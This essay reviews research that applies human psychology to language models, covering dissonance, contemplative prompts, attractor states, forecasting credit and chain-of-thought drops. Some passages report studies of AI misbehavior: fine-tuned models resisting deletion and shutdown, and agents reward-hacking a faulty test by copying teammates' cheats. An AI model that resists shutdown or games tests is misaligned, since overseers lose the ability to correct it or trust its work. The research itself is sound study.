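The students who had a choice and those who did not showed no significant difference in attitude toward the policy. With 1,891 and 1,725 people in the two groups, the study had about an 85% chance of detecting a true difference as small as d = 0.1, ignoring differences between laboratories. Both groups ended up more favorable to the policy than the students who wrote a neutral essay, so writing the essay did have an effect.

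These students behaved much as Lehr and colleagues had predicted GPT-4o would. Writing the essay changed their attitudes, and having a choice made no detectable difference. GPT-4o's behavior was closer to the textbook account of people, in which attitudes change more when the writer has a choice.

### A textbook effect that people did not show

The prediction about GPT-4o relied on two claims, that choice matters in people and that GPT-4o responds as people do. The first claim is now in doubt, which weakens the case for dissonance theory even though the prediction came true. If the claim is false, the prediction came true for some other reason.

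One simpler explanation is that GPT-4o may have imitated accounts of the effect in its training data. Decades of textbooks and popular articles report that people change their attitudes more when they have a choice. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the end of GPT-4o's training data, several months before the publication of the replication that failed to find this effect. The training data therefore probably included many accounts of the effect but not the failed replication. A model that imitates its training data should show a clear effect of choice, and GPT-4o did. The result therefore supports dissonance theory over the continued-tone explanation, but hardly supports it over imitation.

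The argument for reading is inconclusive for two reasons. First, models sometimes exaggerate human tendencies. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports that in 88% of its judgments of competence from photographs, GPT-4o picked the face that human ratings would favor, compared with about 63% for people. If choice has an effect on people that is too small for 39 laboratories to detect, GPT-4o might be imitating and amplifying it. Second, the replication tested only one procedure. Perhaps a reminder that an essay is voluntary no longer makes students feel responsible for it, and a stronger sense of choice would have changed their attitudes.

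Imitation could also produce the effect of choice more simply. In ordinary writing, people who volunteer to praise a politician usually like him more than people who are ordered to. A model that predicts text well should have learned this, and so should give a warmer opinion after a voluntary essay, even if it had never read a textbook account of dissonance and felt no discomfort. This explanation resembles Daryl Bem's *self-perception theory*, which says that we infer our own attitudes from our behavior, much as an outsider would. So even if a psychological theory deserves credit for the result, it may not be Festinger's.

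*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) suggests that these theories are hard to separate. The researchers used Gemma 2, a Google language model, to simulate participants. Before acting, each participant worked through a series of questions based on Festinger's theory, Bem's, or Elliot Aronson's, which limits dissonance to threats to a person's view of themselves as moral and competent. The participants then went through three classic experiments, including the one with the pegs and one in which people expect to eat a worm. Simulations based on each theory reproduced the classic results.

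They did so only after a lot of adjustment by hand. At first, for example, every participant began the day in the same café. This didn't suit some participants' personalities and created dissonance that the researchers had not intended, so they let each participant start somewhere more fitting. Matyas and colleagues are open about this and regard adjustment as part of their method, because it shows what the original theories left unspecified. But the match with the classic results is accommodation and does not favor any of the three theories.

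They also ran a version of the participants with no theory built in, and its attitudes did not change in any of the experiments. This is evidence against the idea that all language models show dissonance effects automatically, whether by imitation or because their training data describes them. It doesn't contradict the GPT-4o result, because the model and tasks were different.

### Models that act out what they have read

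The possibility that models show dissonance effects because they have read about them is a serious rival explanation only if models act on descriptions as well as repeat them. Several experiments suggest that they do. In the Pangolin study (*Taken out of context*, Berglund et al., 2023), models learned to answer in German from descriptions of an assistant that does so, but only when the training text described the assistant in many different ways. So many people have written about cognitive dissonance that it should easily meet that condition.

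In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions of AI in general affect a model's behavior. They trained fairly small models from scratch and varied how much of the training text was about AIs behaving well or badly. Extra documents about misbehaving AIs made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while extra documents about well-behaved AIs cut the rate from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

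In a more recent experiment, the descriptions did not mention the behavior. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, fine-tuned copies of five open-weight models on 1,200 short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. One copy of each model learned that it was its weights, the numbers set during training. Others learned that they were the running process, the whole family of related models, their goal or their preferences. The researchers removed anything from the dialogues that expressed a wish, an intention or a value.

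They then asked the models to approve various changes. The copies that identified with their weights rejected deleting every copy of the weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. Those that identified with the running process rejected its termination 52 points more often. For the copies that identified with their goal, the increase was only 8 points. Across three measures, 72 of 75 comparisons went in the predicted direction. The copies were often more willing than the original models to accept changes to things they had not learned to identify with, so they had not simply become more resistant to change. The copies that identified with their weights approved of being shut down 74% of the time if an identical system would take over, and 18% of the time if the replacement was unrelated.

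A theory of self-preservation would have predicted much of this, but the researchers had put the relevant idea of the self into the models a few hours of training earlier. If training on a definition of "I" can lead a model to resist deletion, training on a textbook's account of choice could probably affect how a model rates Putin. None of these experiments shows that this happened with GPT-4o, and they all used descriptions of AIs, whereas the textbooks describe people. The story experiments of September 2026, in which models picked up habits from human characters, suggest that this difference may not matter much.

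A model can also recognize a particular test. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* compared answers to recognizable and unrecognizable versions of health questionnaires. On an alcohol questionnaire, OpenAI's o1 model scored in the hazardous range when it couldn't tell what the test was, and lower when it could. GPT-4o models changed more on the mental health questionnaires. Lehr and colleagues took their wording about choice from standard dissonance experiments, so GPT-4o may well have recognized it.

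### Tests that separate the rivals

A study of a different bias shows how much a few well-chosen controls can rule out. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked models to put one of two names beside each word in a list of good and bad words. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o favored its own name over Gemini's in 98% of its answers. Through the programming interface, where it wasn't told which model it was, it did so in 53%, which is close to chance.

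The researchers then told GPT-4o that it was Gemini, and it favored Gemini's name almost every time, so the preference can't come from a fixed liking for the name "GPT" picked up from the training text. They also told models that they were Kingo, a made-up model they could not have read about, and the models favored Kingo. The sentence "You are not ChatGPT" did not produce the same preference for ChatGPT, so mentioning the name was not enough.

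None of these controls rules out imitation. People tend to favor themselves, so a model playing a character called Kingo should favor Kingo. The researchers tried to rule out role-play by telling the models to be neutral and unbiased, and Gemini's preference did not change. But people who try to be unbiased often fail, so a faithful imitation might fail too.

The first improvement to the test of choice would be to hold the essay fixed. A researcher can use the programming interface to insert an essay into the conversation as though the model had just written it. The same essay can then follow either an order or an offer of a choice, so nobody has to adjust for its quality afterwards. It can also appear as the user's work. The table gives the results that each explanation predicts, including the view that the model has acquired a real tendency to make its attitudes consistent with its actions.

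| Test | Continued tone | Imitation of people | Reading about dissonance | Tendency toward consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present the same essay as the user's work | Same shift | Probably a smaller shift | Smaller shift | Smaller shift |
| Offer a choice before the same essay | No difference | Little difference, if the 39 laboratories are right | Larger shift | Larger shift |
| First train the model on texts that reverse the effect of choice | No effect of choice | Little change | Effect of choice reverses | Effect of choice persists |

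The third test is the most important because the first two can't distinguish the influence of what a model has read from a real tendency toward consistency. Researchers would fine-tune one copy of the model on a thousand varied articles in which people who have a choice change their attitudes *less*, and another copy on articles about something else. If the effect of choice reversed only in the first copy, the model's reading would be a good explanation of the original effect, but not a proven one, since recent fine-tuning might overpower a tendency with other origins. If the effect persisted, the researchers would need to check that the model had absorbed the articles, for instance by asking it what the articles reported.

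Training a model on articles about an invented effect would test whether it can learn a psychological effect just by reading about it. Suppose the articles report that people change their attitudes more if the experimenter first asks for their shoe size. No theory predicts this, and people presumably don't do it. If the model showed the effect after training and a copy not trained on the articles didn't, the model would have learned it from the descriptions alone.

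Researchers could also use real effects that psychologists discovered after a model's training data ended. If the model shows these effects, it probably didn't learn them by reading about them. But developers sometimes add later text during post-training, and a new finding often follows from older ones or from common sense, so the best candidates are findings that surprised the psychologists who discovered them. Even then, the model could be imitating people, who may have shown the effect in the training text long before any psychologist noticed it.

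Base models can also help test whether the effect of choice comes from training to please users. The prompt that offered GPT-4o a choice also told it which essay the researchers would find more useful, and an assistant trained to please its users might have kept agreeing with them when it rated Putin. A base model has had no such training, so if it shows the effect when it continues a transcript of the experiment, that training is probably not the cause. The test would be worth repeating with a diary or letter that contains none of the language of psychology experiments. If the effect appeared only in the transcript, the model would more likely be following accounts of such experiments in its training data. If it also appeared in the diary or letter, imitation of ordinary writing would be the better explanation.

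All of this needs testing on newer models too. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* compared GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 on a different effect, the tendency to rate a suspect as more guilty when the incriminating evidence comes last. The effect appeared in both models but was much smaller in GPT-5.2.

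## Running the test so that the result cannot be steered: contemplative theories

Even a prediction that contradicts every rival theory can come true only because of how researchers ran the test. They choose the prompts, the models, the comparison, the judge and the results to report, and any of these choices can favor the theory they hope to support, even unintentionally. Work on contemplative theories is a good example because the researchers who ran its best-known experiment published every prompt and the judge's instructions.

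### Four principles in a prompt

*Contemplative Artificial Intelligence*, by Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues, takes four principles mainly from Buddhism. *Mindfulness* means watching your own reasoning as it happens, and *emptiness* means treating every belief and goal as provisional. *Non-duality* is the view that you are not fundamentally separate from others. *Boundless care* is concern for the suffering of all beings. To pilot their design proposal, the researchers put these principles into prompts.

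The test used 100 requests from AILuminate, a benchmark of harmful requests on subjects such as self-harm and hate speech. GPT-4o received each request unchanged and in six contemplative versions. The fullest version added more than 200 words covering all four principles. GPT-4o also scored the answers from 0 to 100.

| Prompt | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Request unchanged | 59.4 | |
| Emptiness | 64.7 | 5.2 |
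| Prior relaxation (questioning one's assumptions) | 68.9 | 9.4 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 | 10.0 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 | 11.8 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 | 12.2 |
| All four principles | 74.7 | 15.3 |

Every gain except the one for emptiness was statistically significant, and the gain for the full prompt was d = 0.96. The researchers also report that contemplative prompts increased cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with d above 7. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

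### What a dated record can do

Researchers *preregister* a study by publishing a dated plan before they collect the data, as the 39 laboratories did for cognitive dissonance. The plan lists the predictions, measurements and analysis, so they can't later choose whichever measure happened to work. Laukkonen and colleagues call their experiments a pilot, and a pilot is a reasonable way to find predictions worth preregistering.

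Preregistration offers less protection with language models than with people. Anyone can try a prompt on a model a hundred times in an afternoon and then register the result as a prediction, whereas nobody could secretly run an experiment on 4,898 students before registering it. The registration date therefore shows only that the prediction came before the official data.

One solution is to register predictions about a model before its release. This also helps with overfitting, because a prompt that someone has revised until it works on GPT-4o is fitted to that model. At the very least, the final test should use models that weren't used to develop the prompt.

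Registering a vague prediction doesn't make it any better. You could register the claim that contemplative prompts make a model wiser, and almost any result would fit it.

The record should also include forecasts from people who don't hold the theory, because their expectations are hard to reconstruct afterwards. Betley's team collected only ratings of surprise, and probabilities would be more useful. For the contemplative prompt, you could recruit forty people who work with language models and randomly assign half to read a summary of the theory. The others would read an equally long summary of ordinary safety prompts. Everyone would then estimate the probability that the full prompt raises the average score by at least ten points.

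If the two groups gave similar answers, knowing the theory would have made no difference to the forecast. Similar answers seem quite likely here, because the prompt tells the model to be "careful about potential harms", and even people who had never heard of emptiness would expect that instruction to make its answers safer.

### A control that differs in one respect

The benchmark experiment compared the contemplative prompts only with the unchanged request. The full prompt differs from that request in its Buddhist ideas, but also in its length, its questions about bias and harm, and its call for compassion. Any of these could have raised the score. Laukkonen and colleagues did not test a prompt of equal length and moral content that left out the contemplative ideas.

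Their results give some reason to think such a prompt would have done well. The prior relaxation prompt was meant to express emptiness in a more structured way, but it consists mostly of ordinary questions, such as what harm an answer could do and what the model doesn't know. It scored four points higher than the emptiness prompt, which relies more on Buddhist ideas. This is weak evidence, because with 21 pairs among the seven prompts, a difference of this size could be chance. The prior relaxation prompt also had the model write out its reflections before answering.

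Ordinary instructions can affect cooperation too. Phelps and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-3.5 cooperated more when prompted to be altruistic or cooperative than when given a neutral prompt, and less when prompted to be selfish or competitive.

A better control would keep the original's length, questions about harm and call for compassion, and replace only the contemplative claims. For example, where the original denies any fundamental separation between self and other, the control could say that every person has rights that others must respect. A researcher who favors the theory might unintentionally write a weak control, so it would be best for several critics to write one each.

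*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) made some progress on this. It compared a 171-word contemplative prompt with no prompt and with four short identities, such as "You are a philosopher," on eight models. The test used 300 harmful requests, mostly about hazardous science and medicine, and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process.

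The contemplative prompt sharply increased the share of safe answers to the harmful requests and led to few extra refusals of the harmless ones, so it doesn't work simply by making models refuse everything. Telling a model that it was an accountant who helps clients evade taxes also made its answers much safer, but largely because it refused more requests of both kinds. That one-sentence identity is not a fair match for 171 words of moral guidance, though, and the main question is still open. *Toward Contemplative LLM* (2026), by other researchers, extends the contemplative approach to mental health.

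### One model is one subject

If you ask GPT-4o the same question 1,000 times, you learn a lot about GPT-4o, but you have still studied only one subject. Suppose you collect 1,000 answers from each of three models with a prompt and 1,000 without it, and about half of all the answers are safe. The prompt raises the share of safe answers by 15 percentage points in the first model and 2 points in the second, and lowers it by 3 points in the third.

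A test that pools all the answers finds an average gain of 4.7 points, which would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. A test that treats each model as one subject has only three numbers, 15, 2 and −3. Their average has a standard error of 5.4 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Both calculations are correct. Together they show that at least some of these three models changed, but that you can't yet say much about models in general.

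Effect sizes have a similar problem, as they did in the dissonance experiments, because Cohen's d depends on how much the answers vary within each group. A cooperation rate can't rise by more than 100 percentage points, so a d above 7 means the typical spread within the groups was less than about 14 points. A d that large may reflect how uniform the model's behavior was more than how much it changed.

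*Prompt-Based Alignment Has a Ceiling*, a hobbyist's replication by Shimo, tested the four principles on three models, with one run per condition. In the smallest, Qwen 2.5, cooperation rose from 52% to 99%, about as large a rise as possible from that starting point, but the effect size (d) was only 1.11. In the other two models, d was 0.18 and 0.32. When Qwen 2.5 played against a program that always defects, the contemplative prompt made it cooperate in 19 of 20 rounds, and it lost 96 to 1. This looks more like following an instruction to be nice than like wisdom.

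Lopez-Sola and colleagues treat each model as one subject, which is the right choice but leaves them with very few subjects. Three of their eight models already gave safe answers more than 90% of the time without a prompt. A fourth went out of service before they could test it on the harmless requests. That left four models for the measure that combines safety with willingness to answer harmless requests. If each model were equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would move in the same direction one time in eight. Six models would all have to move in the same direction to bring that chance below 5%. Models also share much of their training data, so six models provide less evidence than six independent subjects.

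### What the judge rewards

The judge in Laukkonen's benchmark experiment scored more than safety. Wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance made up 40% of the score, and the judge had instructions to look for "deep philosophical understanding". The full prompt asks for compassion, unlike the unchanged request. The entire 15-point effect on the overall score would have appeared if the prompt had raised those three marks by 38 points each and changed nothing else.

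In one published example, a user asks for psychological tricks to stop his girlfriend from leaving. In its ordinary answer, GPT-4o refuses and suggests honest conversation, respect for her choice and counseling. The contemplative answer also steers him away from manipulation, but refers to impermanence and "the illusion of separate selves". The researchers describe the first answer as solid but somewhat clinical, and credit the second with deep wisdom. Some readers would prefer the first. Neither answer helps him manipulate her, so a judge scoring only safety should probably rate them about equally.

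The example also shows why *blind coding*, in which the judges don't know which condition an answer came from, takes more than removing the labels. A judge who reads an answer about the illusion of separate selves can guess the prompt. A researcher can have someone rewrite all the answers in a neutral style before judging, or ask the judge a narrower question. Lopez-Sola and colleagues did the second, asking only whether each answer was safe or gave useful information in response to a harmful request. They also report that their judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed closely with a stronger model on 5,450 answers.

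### Reporting every prediction

Even a perfectly run test can succeed by luck, so readers need to know how many tests the researcher ran. If a theory is false and each test has a 5% chance of a false success, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the researcher reports only that success, the report is accurate, but readers can't tell the result from a real discovery.

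Lopez-Sola and colleagues looked for changes in a model's stated beliefs that correlated with changes in its safety. They show the three strongest of 39 correlations, the strongest being with the belief that moral standards are relative. If there were no real links, 39 independent tests at the 5% significance level would have an 86% chance of producing at least one false positive. The researchers call this analysis exploratory and warn that their significance figures don't account for selecting the strongest correlations, so a reader can treat the link as a hypothesis for a later study to test.

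Reporting every hypothesis tested can also help a theory. Phelps and colleagues proposed ten hypotheses and found convincing support for three. If each had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, three or more would pass only about 1% of the time, so luck is a poor explanation. But hardly anyone would have doubted one of the three, that models prompted to be altruistic or cooperative cooperate more than models prompted to be selfish or competitive.

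### The "spiritual bliss" conversations

In May 2025, Anthropic reported that two copies of Claude talking freely to each other tend to drift into profuse gratitude and then into abstract spiritual or meditative language. The company called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An *attractor* is a state that a system tends to settle into from many starting points.

Nobody seems to have predicted this. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) had described Claude calling itself a "bodhisattva of the digital aeon" (a bodhisattva seeks enlightenment for the sake of all beings), but the people talking to Claude had written many of their prompts to elicit such answers. Laukkonen and colleagues published their proposal in April 2025, a month before Anthropic's report. They described "a kind of inner attractor for compassionate and wise action" that developers should build,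 but did not forecast that existing models would drift toward it on their own.

Contemplative interpretations came after the conversations. *The Emergent Wisdom of Persistent Artificial Intelligence*, a guest post credited to the chatbot Grok on a Buddhist website, treats the conversations as striking confirmation of its view that lasting AI systems tend toward harmony.

A simpler explanation is that two copies of a model share the same habits and reinforce them in each other. If one copy is warm and reflective, the other replies in the same way, and the tone intensifies. Different models should then end up in different places, as Ko and Geiping found in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026). Each model's conversations with a copy of itself began much like the other models' but gradually diverged from them, and each model settled into its own ending. When the researchers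 repeated some of the conversations, the new ones ended in places similar to the originals.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues had two copies of each of seven models exchange 60 messages, starting with "Hello!" and a prompt that gave them complete freedom. Four of the models reached the bliss state: Qwen3 235B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 nano and Grok 4.3 mostly did not. In one conversation, two copies of GPT-4.1 nano ended up offering to help with the layout of a PDF. Two copies of Grok followed a lawsuit about a flood through repeated hearings and appeals.

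When the researchers opened three conversations between copies of DeepSeek with an arithmetic problem, none of them reached bliss. So the opening matters, as we would expect from the simpler explanation. But that explanation doesn't account for why conversations between models from four developers end the same way. The cause might be similar training data, or the invitation to explore freely.

The coding in this study was not blind. The researchers told the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it was identifying phases of the "Spiritual Bliss Attractor", and gave it six phases to choose from, the last two of which counted as bliss. No phase fit the endless lawsuit in Grok's conversation, so the judge put the conversation in phase one, "initialization". The evidence would be stronger if the judge weren't told what the researchers were looking for and could choose from many kinds of ending.

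The models also answered harmful requests more safely after these conversations, and they improved more when the conversation had reached bliss. But the conversations that reached bliss came mostly from Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, and the others mostly from GPT-4.1 nano and Grok, so the comparison is largely between three models and two others. DeepSeek also became safer after talking about arithmetic. The researchers conclude that much of the effect may come from having a long, open-ended conversation rather than from its spiritual content.

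Both explanations could still produce real predictions. Someone who favors the habit explanation could collect single replies from ten new models, have blind judges rank the replies by how warm and reflective they are, and publish the ranking as a forecast of which models will reach bliss. A contemplative theorist could publish a different ranking, based on whatever makes a mind settle according to the theory.

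### Seventeen experiments on cheating

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes much closer to meeting these standards. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments to test whether AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) pick up cheating from one another. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. Agents that cheated wrote code to produce the wrong answer the faulty test expected. Some agents could also read their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

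The hypotheses did come from human social psychology. Vaid cites Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity and Robert Cialdini's work on social norms, which holds that people are more willing to break a rule after seeing others break it with approval. Vaid predicted that agents would copy a cheat most often when the record marked it as accepted, and that a warning from an honest teammate would help least in that case. Both predictions came true. The table gives results from several of the experiments, all with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

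| What the agent saw | Agents who cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, then a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An unlabeled cheat and a warning | 20% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning | 82% |

Before each experiment, Vaid wrote down the design, the number of agents, the main outcome, the analysis and a numerical range for each predicted result. A program flagged suspicious code, and readers who were not told the condition checked all of it and a random tenth of the rest. The readers were also language models, but judging whether code was written to fool a particular test is easier than judging whether an answer is wise.

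Vaid also reports results that don't help the theory. 53 of 84 agents copied the cheat when the cheater posted a message endorsing it, compared with 54 of 84 without the message. This is awkward for a theory in which approval matters. In a set of large networks, cheating spread from neighbor to neighbor on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

Some safeguards are still missing. Vaid will release the registered plans only when the article is published, so for now readers have to trust the dates. The theory supplied the direction of each effect, but the numerical ranges for its size came from the results of earlier experiments. Nobody without the theory made forecasts for comparison, and many programmers might have expected a model to copy working code it had just read.

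The total of 20,111 agents is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because it counts some agents once per round and 16,129 of the total were the same model, gpt-5.6-luna. But Vaid repeated the main comparisons on other models. When the models saw a single accepted cheat, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The theory therefore seems to predict the behavior of several models but not all of them.

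Vaid considers the rival explanation that a teammate's cheat shows the agent how to pass the test. This would explain why most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. It doesn't explain why 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading only a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. These agents had no cheat to copy, and without that sentence only 4 of 68 agents cheated. But they may have taken the sentence as a description of what counted as finishing the job, rather than of what their group would tolerate.

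An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing agents a cheat that the group accepted but that would not work on their own problem. Seeing it should still make them cheat more often if cheating spreads because agents learn what the group tolerates, but it should make little difference if cheating spreads because they learn a method.

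## Scoring how much credit a result earns

A correct prediction earns credit only if the theory gave the result a higher probability than the baseline did. The likelihood ratio measures how much higher, using the baseline as an estimate of the result's probability if the theory is false. If a theory gave a result an 80% chance and the baseline gave it 20%, the ratio is 4, and the odds that the theory is true should rise fourfold.

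Ratios from separate results multiply, so it is easier to add their logarithms. Base-2 logarithms are measured in *bits*, and each bit doubles the odds. A ratio of 4 is worth two bits, and correctly predicting ten coin tosses is worth ten bits.

A forecaster's *log score* is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities they gave to what happened. A perfect score is zero, and every other score is negative. A theory's credit is its log score minus the baseline's. Suppose a theory gives each of three events an 80% chance, and two of them happen. Its log score is log₂ 0.8 + log₂ 0.8 + log₂ 0.2, or about −2.97. A baseline that gives each event a 50% chance scores −3, so the theory's credit is about 0.03 bits.

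Log scores reward people for stating what they believe. If you think an event has a 70% chance and say so, your expected score is −0.88 bits. If you say 90% instead, it falls to −1.10. Giving 99% to something that doesn't happen lowers your score by 6.6 bits, and giving it 100% carries an infinite penalty, which no later success can make up for.

The credit a theory earns depends on both the outcome and the baseline, which is the probability that people who had never heard of the theory gave the result. Suppose a theory assigned a result a probability of 80%, and the result occurred. The theory earns four bits if the baseline was 5%, two if it was 20%, and none if it was 80%. If the baseline was 90%, the theory loses a little credit despite the correct prediction, because people were more confident of the result without it.

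### Six tasks on which thinking hurts people

Language models often do better if they write out their reasoning before answering, a technique called *chain of thought* that was already standard in October 2024. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used human psychology to look for exceptions. They expected reasoning to hurt a model on a task if thinking in words makes people worse at it and if whatever limits people on the task also limits models. They chose six tasks that met the first condition and judged that only the first three in the table met the second.

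| Task | Why thinking hurts people | What step-by-step reasoning did to models |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a string of letters fits a hidden grammar | They can sense the pattern but not put it into words | GPT-4o fell from 87.5% correct to 64.4% |
| Pick out a face seen earlier | Words capture faces poorly | All six models fell, by 2 to 14 points |
| Learn labels for vehicles when the obvious rule has exceptions | They look for a simple rule | GPT-4o needed 12.5 passes through the list, up from 2.9 |
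| Spot contradictory statements | Explaining how both could be true makes them seem compatible | GPT-4o rose from 53% to 94% on one set; Claude 3 Opus fell on all three sets |
| Match water levels in two tilted glasses | Imagining the tilt works better than describing it | No significant change in any of five models |
| Choose the best of four apartments from many facts | The facts overload their memory | Two Claude models improved; Llama 3.1 70B often gave no answer |

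At least one of the human effects, the face effect, seems solid. Xie and Alanwar (2026) report in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that it replicates, though its size depends on when people describe the face. That makes it a better starting point than the effect of choice on attitudes, which 39 laboratories failed to find.

The split between the first three tasks and the other three holds in the published results, but with exceptions. The tables contain 50 comparisons between answers with and without reasoning. Performance was lower with reasoning in 17 of the 18 comparisons on the first three tasks and in 13 of the 32 on the other three. The largest drop on the first three tasks, 36 points, comes from comparing two different models, OpenAI's o1-preview with reasoning and GPT-4o without it.

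Some of the evidence for "no drop" is also weak. The water task had only 100 questions. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, a test of that size would detect a drop in a model's accuracy from 44% to 36% due to reasoning only about one time in five.

The split deserves more credit if the researchers decided which tasks met the second condition before they saw the results. The paper states both conditions before it reports any results, and anyone could have worked out some of the reasons in advance, such as that a model can reread every fact about an apartment and has never tilted a glass. But Liu and colleagues ruled out the contradiction task because models scored near chance on it without reasoning, so reasoning couldn't lower their scores much. They probably learned this by running the task. The explanation also doesn't fit every model, since Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 73%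 on one set without reasoning and fell to 68% with it.

### What the split is worth

Liu and colleagues published no probabilities, so the ones in this table are invented. Every row scores the same outcome, in which models got worse on the first three tasks but not on the others.

| What the theory said in advance | Baseline chance of a drop on each task | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of a drop on all six | 20% | 0 bits |
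| 80% chance of a drop on the first three, 80% chance of no drop on the others | 20% | 6 bits |
| 50% chance of a drop on all six | 20% | 1.9 bits |
| 50% chance of a drop on all six | 10% | 4.4 bits |
| 80% chance of a drop on the first three, 80% chance of no drop on the others | 50% | 4.1 bits |

The top row scores the simple idea that models get worse wherever people do. The theory gains two bits for each correct prediction and loses two for each wrong one, and it finishes with no net gain.

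In the second row, the theory predicted in advance which three tasks would show no drop. It gets no credit for those tasks, because the baseline also gave them an 80% chance of no drop, but it avoids the six bits of losses. Six bits multiply the odds by 64, so a theory that started with a 1% chance of being true would rise to 39%.

A theory that gives every task a 50% chance of a drop outscores the confident theory in the top row, because half of the tasks did show a drop, far more than the baseline predicted. If the baseline chance of each drop was only 10%, the 50% theory earns 4.4 bits.

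The actual forecast was softer than the one in the second row. Liu and colleagues wrote that performance on the last three tasks would "not necessarily" fall. If that means a 50% chance of a drop on each, the forecast earns 4 bits, two fewer than it would have earned without the hedge. If the models had got worse on those tasks too, the hedged forecast would have scored higher than the firmer one.

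### Choosing a fair baseline

As a baseline, Liu and colleagues drew 100,000 random samples of 50 from 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without step-by-step reasoning, and checked each sample against their own 50 comparisons. No sample had a larger average drop in performance, and only 11 had at least as many drops. This implies that about a third of the earlier comparisons were drops.

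The earlier comparisons, from *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), included mathematics, where reasoning helps a lot. Sprague's team also reviewed 1,218 comparisons in 110 papers. Reasoning added an average of 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, models averaged 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without.

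That review came out a month before Liu and colleagues' paper. A forecaster who had read it would have expected reasoning to make little difference to faces or apartments, and might have thought a small drop about as likely as a small gain. If each comparison had a 50% chance of showing a drop, 30 or more drops out of 50 would occur by chance about 10% of the time, even if the comparisons were independent, so by this count the result is not very surprising.

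The size of the drops is much harder to explain with that baseline, because a forecaster who expected little change would not have predicted that GPT-4o would lose 23 points on the grammar task. A theorist who expects large effects should therefore include their size in the prediction, for instance an average drop of at least five points across the models tested. A baseline of 10% or 20% would be reasonable for that prediction.

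The comparison class should consist of tasks that differ from those in the forecast only in the feature the theory picks out. Here that means tasks that involve little mathematics, that models do neither terribly nor perfectly, and that people don't do worse when they think. Random benchmark questions would make the test too easy for the theory.

Apart from the theory, the baseline forecaster should also know everything that was public on the date of the forecast, including how the test works. In the main version of the face task, every face in a question matched the same written description, down to the hair type. An engineer who had never read any psychology could have guessed that putting the face into words would not help. If that engineer had put the chance of a drop at 50%, the theory's 80% forecast would earn 0.7 bits on this task instead of two. But the researchers found similar drops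 in an easier version, in which the descriptions could differ, and the engineer would have been less sure about that one.

A skeptic is a good person to set the baseline in advance, because a skeptic who sets it too high loses credit whenever the predicted result doesn't occur. If several informed people disagree about the baseline, the theory's score should appear under each one.

### What later work on overthinking found

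Two 2025 studies support the idea on tasks close to the original ones. *The Curse of CoT* reports that step-by-step reasoning makes models worse at learning from examples in the prompt, and that the harm grows with the number of examples. Its tasks resemble the grammar task in *Mind Your Step*, where models had to learn a grammar from 15 examples. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* uses games such as chess and blackjack with hidden special rules, which resemble the vehicle task, where the obvious rule had exceptions. On one special rule in chess, models without built-in reasoning scored 55% to 65%, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25%.

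However, reasoning also hurts models on tasks where we have no reason to think it would hurt people. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models, for example, that they had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant mathematics, and asked how many fruits they had. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right. As its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was much steadier, so the effect also depends on the model.

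The amount of reasoning also affects accuracy. According to a 2026 survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, accuracy usually follows an inverted U, first rising as the reasoning gets longer and then falling. On a set of hard science questions in *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), one model scored 41.4% with 2,000 tokens of reasoning, 55.6% with 10,000 and 53.1% with 16,000. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reports that six open models kept reasoning past their most accurate point, which lowered their accuracy by an average of between 6 and 13 points.

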